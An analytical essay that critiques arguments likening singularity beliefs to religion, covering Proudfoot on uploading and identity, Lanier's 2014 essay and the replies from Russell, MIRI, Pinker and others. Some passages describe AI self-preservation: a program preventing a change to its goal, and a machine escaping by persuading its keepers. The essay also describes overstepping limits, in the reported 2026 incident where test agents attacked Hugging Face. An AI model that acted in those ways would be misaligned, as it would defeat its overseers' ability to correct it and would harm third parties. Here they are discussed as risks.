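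A patternist might promise to run only one copy at a time. Proudfoot answers that Moravec himself wanted many copies, kept far apart, to make permanent death unlikely. More importantly, she argues, the promise is a practical response to a logical problem. If one copy, B, would be a mere copy when a second copy, C, exists, then B is a mere copy even when C does not exist.

Some philosophers dispute that last step, holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him or her. Chalmers lists this view as the closest-continuer theory. On this view, B is A if B is the only copy, but if C is an equally good copy, neither B nor C is A. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that whether you wake up after uploading could depend on whether somebody near a distant star has switched on a second copy. Many people find that hard to believe, though it is consistent.

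### The ways out

Moravec's bolder answer was that B and C are both A. On this view a person is like a novel, which remains one novel however many copies are printed. He thought that someone in danger should take comfort from having a copy elsewhere, and that any remaining fear would be "an evolutionary hangover". But he admitted that two running copies would become different people as their experiences diverged. Suppose that B grows into B\* and C into C\*. If B is C, B is B\*, and C is C\*, then B\* must be C\*, yet Moravec says that by then they are two people. Proudfoot is right that Moravec's answer only postpones the contradiction.

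The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a more promising answer by arguing that identity is not what matters. His best-known cases involve dividing a brain. If surgeons put the two halves of your brain into different bodies, and both halves worked, you could not be identical to both resulting people, because they would be different people from each other. But it would be strange to treat the operation as simply your death, since you would have survived if only one half had worked. Parfit concluded that a person can survive as two later people without being either of them.

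A can therefore survive as both B and C. Proudfoot accepts that this removes the contradiction, but objects that "whatever it is that survives my death, it is not me." She acknowledges in a footnote that Parfit thought this a small loss, because he considered this way of dying "about as good as ordinary survival". She does not argue against him. Someone convinced by Parfit can give up patternism as a theory of identity and still want to be uploaded as much as before.

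Bostrom allows that a posthuman might be too different from the original human to be the same person, and says that we can value things other than ourselves. This position is consistent and even generous, but Proudfoot rightly observes that it gives up on resurrection.

Patternism also has trouble with upgrades. Kurzweil and Moravec expect uploaded people to keep adding knowledge and abilities, but a changed pattern is strictly a different pattern, so every improvement would be fatal. Tipler requires only that the patterns before and after be "sufficiently close", but small changes can add up. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent difference, and you upgrade twice, changing a different 6 per cent each time. Each upgrade leaves you the same person, so you should be the same person throughout. But the first and last patterns differ by 12 per cent, so by Tipler's rule you are a different person.

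Patternists could solve this problem by requiring only an unbroken chain of small changes, which is how most people think of growing up. But a chain can split in two, so this does not help with B and C.

Proudfoot next considers whether identity could be vague, an idea she credits to the philosopher Jack Copeland. In fuzzy logic, statements can have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It might be 0.99 true that you are the same person after a small upgrade, but only 0.7 true after a large one. If B and C are both copies of A, "A is B" and "A is C" might each be 0.5 true while "B is C" is completely false. The contradiction disappears because the third step of the argument no longer holds in this logic.

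She has three replies. The first is that nobody has explained what it means for "This person is you" to be half true, and writing 0.5 beside the sentence doesn't explain it.

The second is a proof that the philosopher Gareth Evans published in 1978. Suppose it is indeterminate whether A is B. Then B has the property of being indeterminately identical to A. But A lacks that property, because A is definitely A. One thing cannot both have and lack a property, so A and B are different things, which contradicts the assumption that the matter was indeterminate.

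Her third reply is that partial truth is not enough for immortality, because people who hope to live forever want it to be definitely true that they will be there. This is a good point about what believers hope for, but if identity over time is vague, it isn't definitely true that anyone survives to ninety either.

Proudfoot acknowledges that philosophers have more technical theories of identity that might rescue patternism. She compares the paradoxes to the problem of evil in traditional religion, "not necessarily unsolvable, but the believer needs a very good answer". The duplication argument refutes the simple patternism of Moravec and Tipler, since nobody can consistently hold that having the same pattern is enough to make someone the same person. Its force against more careful versions depends on how bad it would be to survive only in Parfit's sense.

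### What the identity argument leaves standing

If the argument is sound, a computer copy of you is not you, so uploading by copying cannot save anyone from death. That would refute an important part of the salvation claim but not the rest, because machines might still cure diseases, keep our biological bodies alive for centuries or prevent human extinction.

The explosion claim is also unaffected. Chalmers's emulation argument requires a simulated brain that behaves like a human one, whether or not the simulation is the person whose brain was scanned. Bostrom has pointed out that people could copy an upload very quickly to obtain a huge supply of skilled labour. A thousand copies of a good programmer could work on building better machines even if the original programmer were dead. The argument also doesn't imply any date for the arrival of superintelligence.

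Proudfoot's argument does not refute the danger claim either, and if anything it reveals a further danger. In what Chalmers calls destructive uploading, a machine destroys the brain while recording it, perhaps by freezing it and analysing it layer by layer. If Proudfoot is right, a society that accepted patternism might kill many people who thought they were becoming immortal.

### Kurzweil's concession

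Bringsjord and colleagues had little evidence that any particular believer stayed confident after seeing an argument fail, but Proudfoot has some. Kurzweil admits that if someone ran a copy of his mind while he was still alive, the copy would not be him, even if he were then destroyed. That is inconsistent with patternism, yet he writes, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's remark that faith consists in believing what seems false to our understanding.

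This is the best evidence of fideism that any of the critics produced, though it concerns only Kurzweil and one of his beliefs. Calling it fideism may also overstate what he was doing. People often keep a theory that faces an unsolved puzzle because they expect somebody to solve it, and Kurzweil calls his difficulties "dilemmas", not refutations. But he never explains how the puzzle could be solved, and admitting that the copy is not him damages his theory more than an ordinary unsolved puzzle would.

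Proudfoot's second example is weaker. Kurzweil says no objective test can prove that a machine is conscious, but that he would accept as conscious any machine that seemed so. Proudfoot calls this belief without justification, and cites Martin Luther on not consulting reason. But everyone judges other people to be conscious from how they look and behave, and few would call that faith. The question is whether the same evidence is as good when it comes from a machine.

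Proudfoot is more persuasive about the mass resurrection that Moravec and Tipler expect. Moravec thinks that future minds will have a vast number of clues to the details of past lives. Proudfoot answers that the clues would fit many different pasts. It is also unclear why such minds would resurrect anyone. Tipler suggests that they would feel obliged to honour their "ultimate parents", but she replies that we do not honour our closest primate relatives. If machines wanted total knowledge of the past, as Tipler supposes, they would presumably simulate the worst human lives as well as the happy ones.

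### Fear of death

Proudfoot uses terror management theory, which three American psychologists developed in the 1980s, to suggest why people might find digital immortality attractive. According to the theory, human beings have a drive to stay alive but also know that they will die, which would terrify them if they had no defence against it. They defend themselves by holding on to a view of the world that gives life meaning and offers some kind of immortality, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. Proudfoot writes that we can see the singularity hypothesis as "a new-and-improved therapy for death anxiety", based on AI and neuroscience instead of revelation.

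In a footnote to that sentence, she says that this does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of traditional religion. That makes her one of the more careful critics, since superintelligence may be coming even if some of the people who expect it are mainly afraid of dying.

She also says that techno-supernaturalism manages terror no better than traditional religion does, because its promises rest on faith and it has no good account of survival. But the theory is about what calms people, and a false promise can calm someone who believes it. Under that theory, her objections would make the promise less calming only for people who read and accepted them.

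In a well-known 1994 test of the theory, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some Americans to imagine their own deaths and others to imagine watching television. Those who had thought about death then expressed more pro-American views, as one would expect if reminders of death make people cling to their culture. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. They could not reproduce the result under any conditions, with or without the original researchers' advice. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, gives the average difference between the groups as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could be zero or small.

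Three defenders of the theory, including its co-founder Tom Pyszczynski, objected to an earlier draft of the replication. They said the plan had called for at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory, and they found a significant effect when they left out the laboratories that fell short. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect.

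Other results are mixed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report several more failed replications. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many of the reported effects may be spurious. In the *Registered Replication Report* on a different experiment, researchers in 22 laboratories succeeded in getting people to think about death. That supports only the first step of the theory, which also holds that such thoughts make people defend their beliefs.

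None of these experiments was about the singularity. A more direct test would measure how much believers in it fear death. Jong, Ross and colleagues explain in *The religious correlates of death anxiety* that the theory predicts that firm believers and firm unbelievers in a religion fear death least and the undecided fear it most. Proudfoot offers no such measurements for people who hope to be uploaded. Her suggestion would in any case explain only the salvation claim, since believing that machines will soon kill everyone would not calm a fear of death.

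### Heylighen's reply

The volume includes a short response by Francis Heylighen, a Belgian complex systems researcher. Heylighen liked the parallels with religion and went further than Proudfoot, saying it seemed obvious to him that religion had directly inspired the technological version. He noted that Tipler is a devout Catholic. He thought even an atheist may want to reinterpret the afterlife scientifically so that the idea loses its power to convert people. He gave no evidence that Moravec or Bostrom had done this.

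Heylighen disliked the identity argument, which he called "analytic nitpicking". In his view, logicians' rules about identity do not apply to persons, because personal identity is vague and changes with time and context. He had become a very different person from the boy he was forty years earlier, but the two were continuous because the rough outline of his body and personality had never been interrupted. A person rebuilt by a machine decades after death lacks this continuity, as well as the original body and surroundings. He thought Proudfoot should have concentrated on this, because Heylighen regards interacting with the world through a body as part of having a mind.

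Heylighen's charge of "nitpicking" is unfair. Anyone deciding whether to let a machine destroy their brain has good reason to care whether the copy will be the same person, and Proudfoot did discuss vague identity at some length. Heylighen is more convincing about continuity, which explains why most of us think we survive growing old but doubt we would survive being rebuilt from records. But continuity can branch too, as in Parfit's divided brain, so Heylighen's account still faces the logical problem he dismisses.

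Heylighen's standard also allows one form of digital immortality. He thinks his identity could continue if surgeons gradually replaced parts of his body with electronic circuits and he could still sense and act on the world.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers had worked out a similar idea in his 2010 article. He first asked whether an upload would be conscious, which Proudfoot also doubts. He imagined tiny machines replacing the cells of a brain one at a time, each doing exactly what the old cell did. The person would behave normally throughout, but consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing a single cell would make it vanish. If it faded, people would have very little experience left while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that it would most probably stay.

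That argument is plausible, but it assumes that an artificial part can do everything a cell does. It also relies on our finding it hard to believe that someone could be so wrong about their own experience.

Chalmers treats identity separately from consciousness, because an upload could be conscious without being you. He imagines a machine that scans a man called Dave without harming him and produces a digital copy. The natural view is that the living man is still Dave and the copy is somebody else. If so, it is hard to see how killing the living man could turn the copy into Dave. This is the same problem Proudfoot raises, but here one of the two candidates is still in his original body.

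Chalmers then considers a slower procedure. Doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way, and after 100 months none of the original is left. It seems absurd to say that Dave died in any particular month. If he is the same person after each step, he must be the same person at the end. Anyone who denies this has to say which step killed him. Since the doctors could replace as little as one cell at a time, they may have to say that losing a single cell can be fatal.

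As Chalmers recognises, this has the form of a slippery-slope argument. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Dave might likewise die gradually. Chalmers answers that, in that case, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too. A philosopher who thinks we are essentially living organisms could reply that the cases differ because the body replaces living matter with living matter, while the doctors replace it with silicon.

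In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, while 31 per cent favoured the view that the person would die. Chalmers was unsure whether a person would survive sudden, destructive uploading and said he would hesitate before trying it. He was "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, especially if they stayed conscious throughout.

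Gradual uploading is the most defensible version of digital immortality, but it would help only people who were alive when it became available, and Chalmers thought he might not live that long. People who died earlier would have to hope that a superintelligence could rebuild them from brain scans, recordings and writings. He did not know whether that would count as survival, and he doubted that our successors would want to rebuild everyone. He joked that he would write about uploading so that they might reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

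## Jaron Lanier's 2014 essay on AI as a myth and a religion

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality and then at Microsoft Research, had connected the singularity with the fear of death before Proudfoot did. In *First Church of Robotics*, published in the New York Times in August 2010, he wrote that computer scientists are "as terrified by the human condition as anyone else" and want an answer to death. He thought this fear helped explain the appeal of Singularity University. According to Lanier, people there believed that the internet would suddenly turn into a superintelligent AI and take over the world. Some expected it to kill everyone, and others expected it to digitise people so that they could live forever. Lanier called this a new religion and asked engineers to keep their religious ideas out of their work.

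Lanier used the word "religion" partly because no instrument could ever confirm that a person's consciousness had moved into a computer. But he said that all thoughts about consciousness depend equally on faith, so the problem is not specific to Singularity University. The Frailest Thing blog post *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* objected that the religion was much older than Lanier supposed, and cited David Noble's history.

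Most of the 2010 article is more practical. IBM had just unveiled a machine that could play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Lanier thought the public would have learned more about how to use the machine if IBM had called it a new kind of search engine. He also complained that AI gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Companies expected the public to let algorithms assess a student's progress or a homeowner's credit, but they wanted Steve Jobs, not an algorithm, to choose the features of a new phone.

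### The essay and its occasion

By 2014 public discussion had turned from Kurzweil's hopes to Bostrom's fears. That November, Lanier visited John Brockman, who runs Edge, a website where scientists and technologists discuss ideas. Lanier had been reading news reports of warnings about AI from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and he talked about them for an hour without interruption. Edge published the talk on 14 November as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). In his introduction, Brockman names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of the new interest in the subject, but Lanier discusses only Musk and Hawking.

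Lanier separates the techniques of AI from the mythology around them. He likes the techniques, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on face recognition. *Jaron Lanier* (Socrates, 2011), the page for an earlier interview, describes him as neither a technophobe nor a Luddite. The mythology is the belief that programs are becoming a new form of life that will surpass us and take over. He thinks this belief influences people who welcome the prospect as much as those who dread it. He calls AI in this sense a "fake thing" and says it would probably threaten us less if it were real.

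He rejects both the explosion claim and the danger claim. But much of the essay is about the harm these beliefs do, and a true belief can also do harm. Someone who learns that a comet is about to hit the earth, for example, may stop going to work. Lanier's arguments therefore need to be separated by what they would show and by whether they depend on the comparison with religion.

### Broken promises and unchecked advice

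Lanier's first complaint is that the mythology leads people to promise too much, such as that cars will soon drive themselves everywhere or programs hold a full conversation. When these promises are not met, investors withdraw, start-ups fail and researchers lose their careers. People in the field call such a period an AI winter.

As Lanier says, this criticism is widely shared. It doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, because any industry can promise too much and suffer for it. It also applies only to the claim about dates. In 2014 it was premature to promise a program that could hold a full conversation, but language models can now do this.

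Lanier next criticizes programs that recommend films, books or people to date. He says that we learn as children to get along with others, so we tend to accept a program's description of us. He adds that we can't compare its recommendations with what we would have chosen without it. His example is Netflix, whose recommendations he thought distracted viewers from how few films it could stream.

A deeper problem is that the data mix what people like with what the system persuaded them to try. Suppose a music service shows a song to a million people, and 100,000 of them play it, mostly because it is at the top of the page. The service counts these plays as evidence of taste and recommends the song to more people. Lanier concludes that such a system may only be measuring which manipulations work. To learn about taste, it would have to observe people it had not influenced.

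This is a good argument, although he goes too far in saying there is "no way to know" how much is manipulation. A company could withhold recommendations from a random 1 per cent of its users and compare their choices with everyone else's. Lanier could answer that these users would still hear the recommended songs from their friends, but the company would still learn something from an imperfect comparison.

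He describes the outcome as "mass incompetence", in contrast to Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The mythology matters here only because it would explain why people defer to the program. Lanier thinks they do so because they believe it is intelligent. He offers no evidence of this, and people also follow bestseller lists without believing the lists are intelligent.

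### The unpaid translators

The essay's best argument is about automatic translation. For three decades, researchers looked for a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got better results by collecting an enormous number of human translations and matching new sentences to them phrase by phrase. Because slang and the news change every day, the programs need a constant supply of new examples. These come from millions of human translators, most of whom don't know about it and receive nothing for it.

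Lanier expects the objection that new technology has always destroyed old jobs, as cars did those of buggy-whip makers. He answers that drivers no longer needed the whips, whereas translation programs still need the translators. One could also reply that translators get free online services in return, but these do not help a person who falls ill. Lanier compares this to being a musician who must play every night to get paid, and says that people invented savings, property and regular employment because they can't always work.

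The argument is persuasive, and would be just as persuasive without the comparison of AI to a god. Lanier thinks that companies can present a program as a freestanding intelligence only by ignoring the people behind it. That presentation may make the translators easier to forget, but companies have a simpler reason for not paying them, which is to save money. By his own account, digitisation had already hurt recording musicians, investigative journalists and photographers, and that did not require anyone to believe in a thinking machine.

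The argument also doesn't establish how capable machines will become. It shows that the translation programs of 2014 depended on people. A superintelligence could depend on people's examples too, and it would be no less intelligent if its makers hadn't paid for them.

### Acceleration towards an unknown goal

Lanier turns next to brain science, where nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thought. Some enthusiasts reply that our understanding is growing exponentially, so we will soon understand everything. Lanier objects that we can't use accelerating progress to predict when we will arrive if we don't know how far we have to go. He calls the enthusiasts' attitude "premature mystery reduction" and thinks it influenced the Human Brain Project, a large publicly funded programme in Europe.

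That is true in general, but steady exponential growth is a special case. Imagine a traveller who covers one mile in the first year and twice as far in each year as in the year before. After *t* years the traveller has gone

2^*t* − 1 miles.

A traveller whose speed doubles every year takes about ten years to go 1,000 miles and about twenty to go a million. A thousandfold error in the distance therefore changes the arrival date by only ten years. If the speed doubles every five years instead, the same error changes the date by about fifty years. This helps explain how Kurzweil could be so confident of his date without knowing exactly how complicated the brain is.

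The predicted date still depends on progress continuing to accelerate and leading towards an understanding of the brain. Lanier touches on this when he says that reality can be as impressive in its obstacles as we are in our acceleration. Nobody had shown that understanding of the brain doubles at any regular rate, and faster hardware may not lead to it. These doubts weaken the prediction more than not knowing how much remains to be learned. They have nothing to do with religion and would apply equally to a promise to cure every cancer by 2045.

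### The god and its priests

Lanier relies on the comparison with religion only when he describes the believers. He says that technically minded people reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific, and then re-create the old superstitions. In his account, they expect an end of days, when a new being will gain supreme power. He compares this being to a god that runs the world, that people can perhaps influence by prayer and should regard with "terrified awe". He adds that this is only one idea of God, and a superstitious one.

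The resemblance to religion is closer for some believers than for others. Bostrom, for example, wants people to work out how to control a machine before anyone builds it, whereas a person who prays wants to influence a god who already exists. Bostrom also does not call for awe of the machine. The resemblance alone does not refute the claim of an intelligence explosion.

Lanier also compares the owners of the largest computers to priests, who he says have often persuaded people to serve a god when those people were really serving the priests. In the same way, he says, the owners can claim that translators are helping the AI, although the money goes to the owners. He compares this to telling labourers that they are building the pyramids for a deity.

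The comparison restates the argument about translators vividly but adds little to it, since the owners profit whether the public regards their programs as gods or as calculators. It is also a poor fit for the men whose warnings provoked the essay. Hawking did not own a computer company, and by Lanier's own account Hawking and Musk said that the machines must be stopped, whereas priests seldom ask the public to prevent their god from arriving.

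The comparison does capture how people escape blame by attributing their decisions to something greater than themselves. Lanier had made the same complaint in 2010 without referring to a god. He is also generous to the believers, saying that he likes most of the people who have done well in the digital economy, just as he likes many religious people whose doctrines he thinks harmful.

### The killer drones

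Lanier answers the claim that AI is dangerous with a thought experiment in which somebody finds a way to print small, cheap drones that fly around and kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI takes over the printers and sends out the same drones. Lanier thinks it makes no difference which of these happens, and says that even a random process could do the same harm if there were enough drones.

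What causes the problem, he argues, is the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Society will have to find some way of preventing people from doing harm with such devices. He suspects that people in technology talk about AI because they do not want to face this political problem. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The drones do the same harm whether people, an AI or chance directs them.
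2. If what directs the drones makes no difference to the harm, worrying about AI distracts us from the real problem.
3. So we should control the drones and stop worrying about the AI.

The first step is true in Lanier's story only because he stipulates that his AI does "exactly the same thing" as the teenagers. People who fear superintelligence think it would do something different and more effective. Who controls the equipment matters a great deal even when the equipment is the same, just as a stronger chess player is harder to beat with identical pieces.

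If the drones attacking a city fly at random, people can stay indoors until the batteries run out. Teenagers are more dangerous because they can choose their targets, but they need sleep, fear prison and sometimes inform on one another. Each can steer only a few drones at a time. A capable AI might steer thousands, study the city's defences and change its tactics every hour, and prison would not deter it. So the harm and the measures that might prevent it would probably differ in each case.

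*Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a similar objection in a note. It compared calling the AI unimportant beside the actuator to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. The comparison slightly understates the importance of hands, which humans also needed, but other apes have hands and do not rule the planet.

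A clever enough opponent can also find another actuator. If a government successfully banned the drones, the teenagers might give up, but a superintelligence might persuade or pay people to act for it. Vinge's imprisoned machine escaped by giving its keepers advice. Controlling actuators therefore works best against the opponents people worry about least, those with few alternatives.

MIRI also replied to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had said that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. It cited Knight Capital, which automated trading programs nearly bankrupted faster than any human could react. The programs were not especially intelligent, and they killed nobody, but human traders would have made the same mistakes slowly enough for somebody to stop them.

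Lanier is right that controls on dangerous devices would protect us from people as well as from machines. He was also right in 2014 that no existing AI could carry out his second scenario, and he limited that remark to "for the time being". But this doesn't make thinking about AI a distraction, because a society can regulate drones and study AI at the same time. Sometimes the two subjects are the same. Two days before Edge published the essay, the New York Times ran a front-page article by John Markoff, *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*. A government regulating such weapons has to decide, among other things, what chooses the targets.

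In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI reported the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames OpenAI. He says the company took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released it with poor containment, because it wanted to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway.

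Newport holds people responsible and traces their recklessness to a belief about superintelligence, which supports Lanier. But his account does not support the first step of the drone argument, because negligent people and badly behaved software can both cause the same accident. Hugging Face would have been safer if the software had behaved differently, so it mattered what was directing the attack.

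### Smolin, Pinker, Kelly and McCorduck

Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words on the essay and the broader topic, and Edge lists eighteen contributors. Several were as sceptical as Lanier, though usually for other reasons. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people who worried about the singularity seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

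MIRI replied that neither Bostrom nor its own researchers argued this way. They gave very wide date ranges, and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most leading AI scientists did. In a survey of the most cited living AI scientists, the median answers were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. MIRI wanted research to start early because it expected the safety problem to take several decades to solve. Smolin's objection, like Lanier's remark about acceleration, therefore applies to Kurzweil but not to Bostrom.

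The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He described intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argued that an intelligent machine need not have the goal of ruling anyone, since the ambition of human despots comes from natural selection, which did not produce computers.

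Pinker is right about this, and MIRI agreed with him. But MIRI was worried about instrumental convergence, which requires no ambition. Its example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Thelot's essay on the AI apocalypse also left this worry unanswered.

Pinker made a better objection in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that a machine could pursue one goal in ways that endangered people only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to have plenty of time to learn from each new version. This objection addresses the danger claim directly and does not rely on claims about the psychology of males or machines. However, it assumes slow progress, and progress since 2015 has been much faster than he expected. It also assumes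 that engineers will use the time well.

In a later essay, Pinker placed fear of AI in a long series of imagined disasters, from Pandora and Faust to Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. He said disaster scenarios are easy to play out in our imaginations, where nobody has to give probabilities. That is a reasonable warning against vivid stories, but we can't tell from past false alarms whether a new one is also false.

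Kelly also questioned the part of the usual story in which an AI reprograms itself so that outsiders can't change it, because he did not see how this would benefit the AI. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. Suppose a program's goal is to win chess games and its owners plan to change that goal to losing them. The change would be disastrous for its current goal, so the program has a reason to prevent it. MIRI allowed an exception for a machine that trusts the person making the change to do it better than the machine could.

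Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, was closer to Bostrom's view. She agreed with him that we must use our own deepest intelligence to enjoy the benefits of AI without succumbing to its perils. She expected lawyers and philosophers, as well as computer scientists, to study the problem slowly and keep revising their views. That approach is very unlike an apocalyptic sect's, though it also makes the danger sound more manageable than MIRI thought it was.

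### Russell and the badly specified goal

The most important reply came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He began by recalling that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell argued that an expert who declares something impossible, or centuries away, may be proved wrong within days.

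The story is a little less impressive than it sounds. Szilard had the idea within a day, but he did not demonstrate the underlying reaction in uranium until March 1939, more than five years later. And people remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong. Russell wrote that the story proves nothing about AI, but he thought a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough to justify concern.

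His own argument was that the main worry is simply a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, and it did not rely on a Frankenstein story. By quality he meant how well the machine's actions are likely to serve the goal its designer gave it. He saw two problems with this. The goal may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to specify. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, as MIRI also argued.

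Russell gave a mathematical reason why a small mismatch can matter so much, in a passage that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced on its website. If a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), it will often push the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those others, we may hate the result.

For example, a program might have 100 units of water from a reservoir to divide between farms, households and a river, so *n* is 3. Its goal is to grow as many crops as possible, and every extra unit helps the farms, so *k* is 1. The best solution is to give the farms all 100 units. This leaves no water for fish because the goal doesn't include them, not because the program is hostile to them. A less competent program might have missed the best solution and left 30 units in the river. Greater competence therefore makes the outcome worse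 for us, at least when the things we forgot to mention compete with the goal for the same resources. If the level of the river had no effect on the crops, the program would have no reason to change it.

Russell described a particular technical problem, as Lanier had asked people to do instead of telling stories about artificial life. His argument does not require the machine to be conscious, have evil intent or come alive at some moment. He agreed that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those based on Moore's law or on evil intent emerging spontaneously, but complained that many contributors had answered these and ignored the better ones.

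Lanier could still say that "sufficiently capable" assumes what he doubts. If a program runs one reservoir badly, an engineer will correct it. The program threatens humanity only if it can outwit the engineer, and Russell's argument does not show that anyone will build such a machine. The danger claim therefore still depends on some reason to take the explosion claim, or something like it, seriously. But a reason to think such machines are possible would be enough, and Lanier's essay does not argue that they are impossible.

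Lanier's and Russell's views were also closer than they seemed. Lanier's recommendation system learns which manipulations work because its goal depends on what users click rather than whether the advice is good for them. In Russell's terms, the users' judgement is one of the variables left out of the goal, and a more competent system would manipulate them better. The two men could have agreed about what had gone wrong, although Lanier called the result nonsense and Russell would call it a badly specified goal.

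Russell wanted the field to change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, much as containment is an ordinary part of nuclear fusion research. He did not want governments to regulate basic research. In another contribution to Edge, he suggested that a machine might learn what people value by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, so that nobody would have to write down every value in advance. However, people often act against their own values, so a machine watching someone who is trying to give up smoking might conclude that the person wants cigarettes. Proving alignment was also an ambitious goal, and people's values conflict with one another. These difficulties are reasons to doubt Russell's solution, and they make the problem he described look harder.

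### Lanier since 2014

Lanier has kept to his main view. The writings listed on his website include *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), *There is no A.I.* (2023) and an April 2025 piece for Nature, *The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI*. Pangambam (2026), in *StarTalk*, introduces a May 2026 podcast interview in which Lanier discussed AI as a human collaboration rather than an independent creature. Two months later, Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, wrote that Lanier's ideas had become more prescient with age.

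Lanier explained this view at greater length on Beauty at Work's podcast *The Promise and Peril of AI* on 31 December 2025. He said one can think of a large model such as ChatGPT as a thing in itself, or as a set of connections that includes the people who supplied the data. In the second view, it is rather like Wikipedia with a lot of statistics added. He compared this to an optical illusion that shows either two vases or a lamp, and said there is "no absolute truth to one or the other".

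This position is milder than his 2014 one, when he called AI in the first sense a fake. He now recommends the second way for its benefits. He says Microsoft's customers get clearer answers when they ask a model what has worked for other people instead of treating it as an oracle. He also meets undergraduates who are depressed because they think AI will make them obsolete, and he believes they would be happier if they expected to create new kinds of data that the models need.

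These may be good reasons to describe AI as a collaboration, but we can't infer from them what it will be able to do. Calling the agents that attacked Hugging Face a collaboration of millions of people would not have stopped them. Wikipedia is also a collaboration of many people, but unlike those agents, it does not break into other companies' computers.

Lanier also argues against the explosion claim itself. He told Beauty at Work that anyone who believes computers can become arbitrarily intelligent must assume that people will stop being creative. He reasons that if people keep inventing things, models will always have something to learn from them. His conclusion does not follow, because machines could learn from new human work and still surpass the people who produced it. Programs have already learned to play Go better than any human by playing only against themselves.

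In the same conversation he called the claim that we can already train a superintelligence a "golden calf", after the idol in Exodus, and said that losing faith in human creativity has to be a kind of sin. His host had asked about religion, which helps explain the religious vocabulary. But in 2010 he had told engineers to keep religious ideas out of their work, and by 2025 he seemed to object less to faith in general than to faith in machines.

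He defended this by saying that where we can't know something for certain, we may legitimately rely on pragmatism, intuition, faith or even aesthetics. This is close to William James's view that we may believe something when the evidence cannot decide. It may be a fair way to choose between two descriptions of ChatGPT if both fit the facts equally well. But it doesn't help settle whether machines will surpass us, because evidence does bear on that question, and a believer in the singularity could defend their belief in the same way.

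## Two comparisons with religion by philosophers in 2015

The year after Lanier likened superintelligence to a deity, two philosophers compared other parts of the debate with religion. Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, described people who expect thinking machines and people who rule them out as rival churches. John Danaher, who taught law at the National University of Ireland in Galway, compared one step in Bostrom's reasoning with a step some philosophers take when defending belief in God. Floridi wrote mostly to mock, but Danaher wanted to repair the argument he was criticising, and his comparison is more useful.

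### Floridi's two churches

Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, complains that philosophers like to reduce every question to two opposite answers. On AI, one camp, which he names the Church of Singularitarians, believes in what he calls true AI, meaning machines like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as opposed to Siri on a phone. The other, the Church of AItheists, denies that such machines can exist.

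He ascribes three dogmas to the Singularitarians:

1. Some form of superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. There is a major risk that it will dominate humanity.
3. The present generation has a primary responsibility to prevent this event or to make sure that it benefits humanity.

This creed fits Bostrom much better than Kurzweil, because it includes the danger claim and the explosion claim without a definite date, and leaves out uploading and the end of death. Floridi still finds in it an "eschatological perspective of human salvation", along with a struggle between good and evil and an apocalyptic sense of urgency. But the only salvation the third dogma requires is avoiding a disaster, which is also the aim of flood defences. If the first two dogmas were true, most people would accept something like the third without any religious motive.

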